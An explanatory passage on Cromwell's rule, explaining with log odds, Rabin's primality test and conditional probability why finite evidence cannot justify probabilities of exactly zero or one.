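### Should anyone assign probability one?

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving probability zero or one to any statement that isn't a matter of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Under Bayes' theorem, a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. An engineer who gives probability zero to "this verifier has a bug" would have to keep that belief even after seeing the verifier prove a false statement.

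Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008) uses log odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, to explain why finite evidence cannot make us certain. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 99% has about 4.6, and 99.9999% has about 13.8. Each independent piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from the log odds. A probability of one has infinite log odds, so no finite amount of evidence can raise a lower probability to one.

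In Rabin's test, every pass adds at least $\log 4$, or about 1.4, to the log odds that the number is prime. Twenty passes add at least 27.7, and even a million add only a finite amount. A witness proves that the number is composite, but a person who has seen a computer report one still has to allow for a fault in the computer, so that person's log odds stay finite too.

Cromwell's rule concerns what a person should believe about the world, so probabilities of zero and one remain useful in mathematics, where they describe a model.

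The rule also allows conditional certainty. If a conclusion $C$ follows from premises $A$, then $C$ is true in every case where $A$ is, so $P(C\mid A)=1$ whenever $A$ has a positive probability. How confident a person should be in $C$ itself also depends on how sure they are of the premises. If they are 99% sure of the premises and see that $C$ follows from them, consistency requires at least 99% confidence in $C$. If they might have misjudged whether $C$ follows, their confidence in $C$ should take that doubt into account too.
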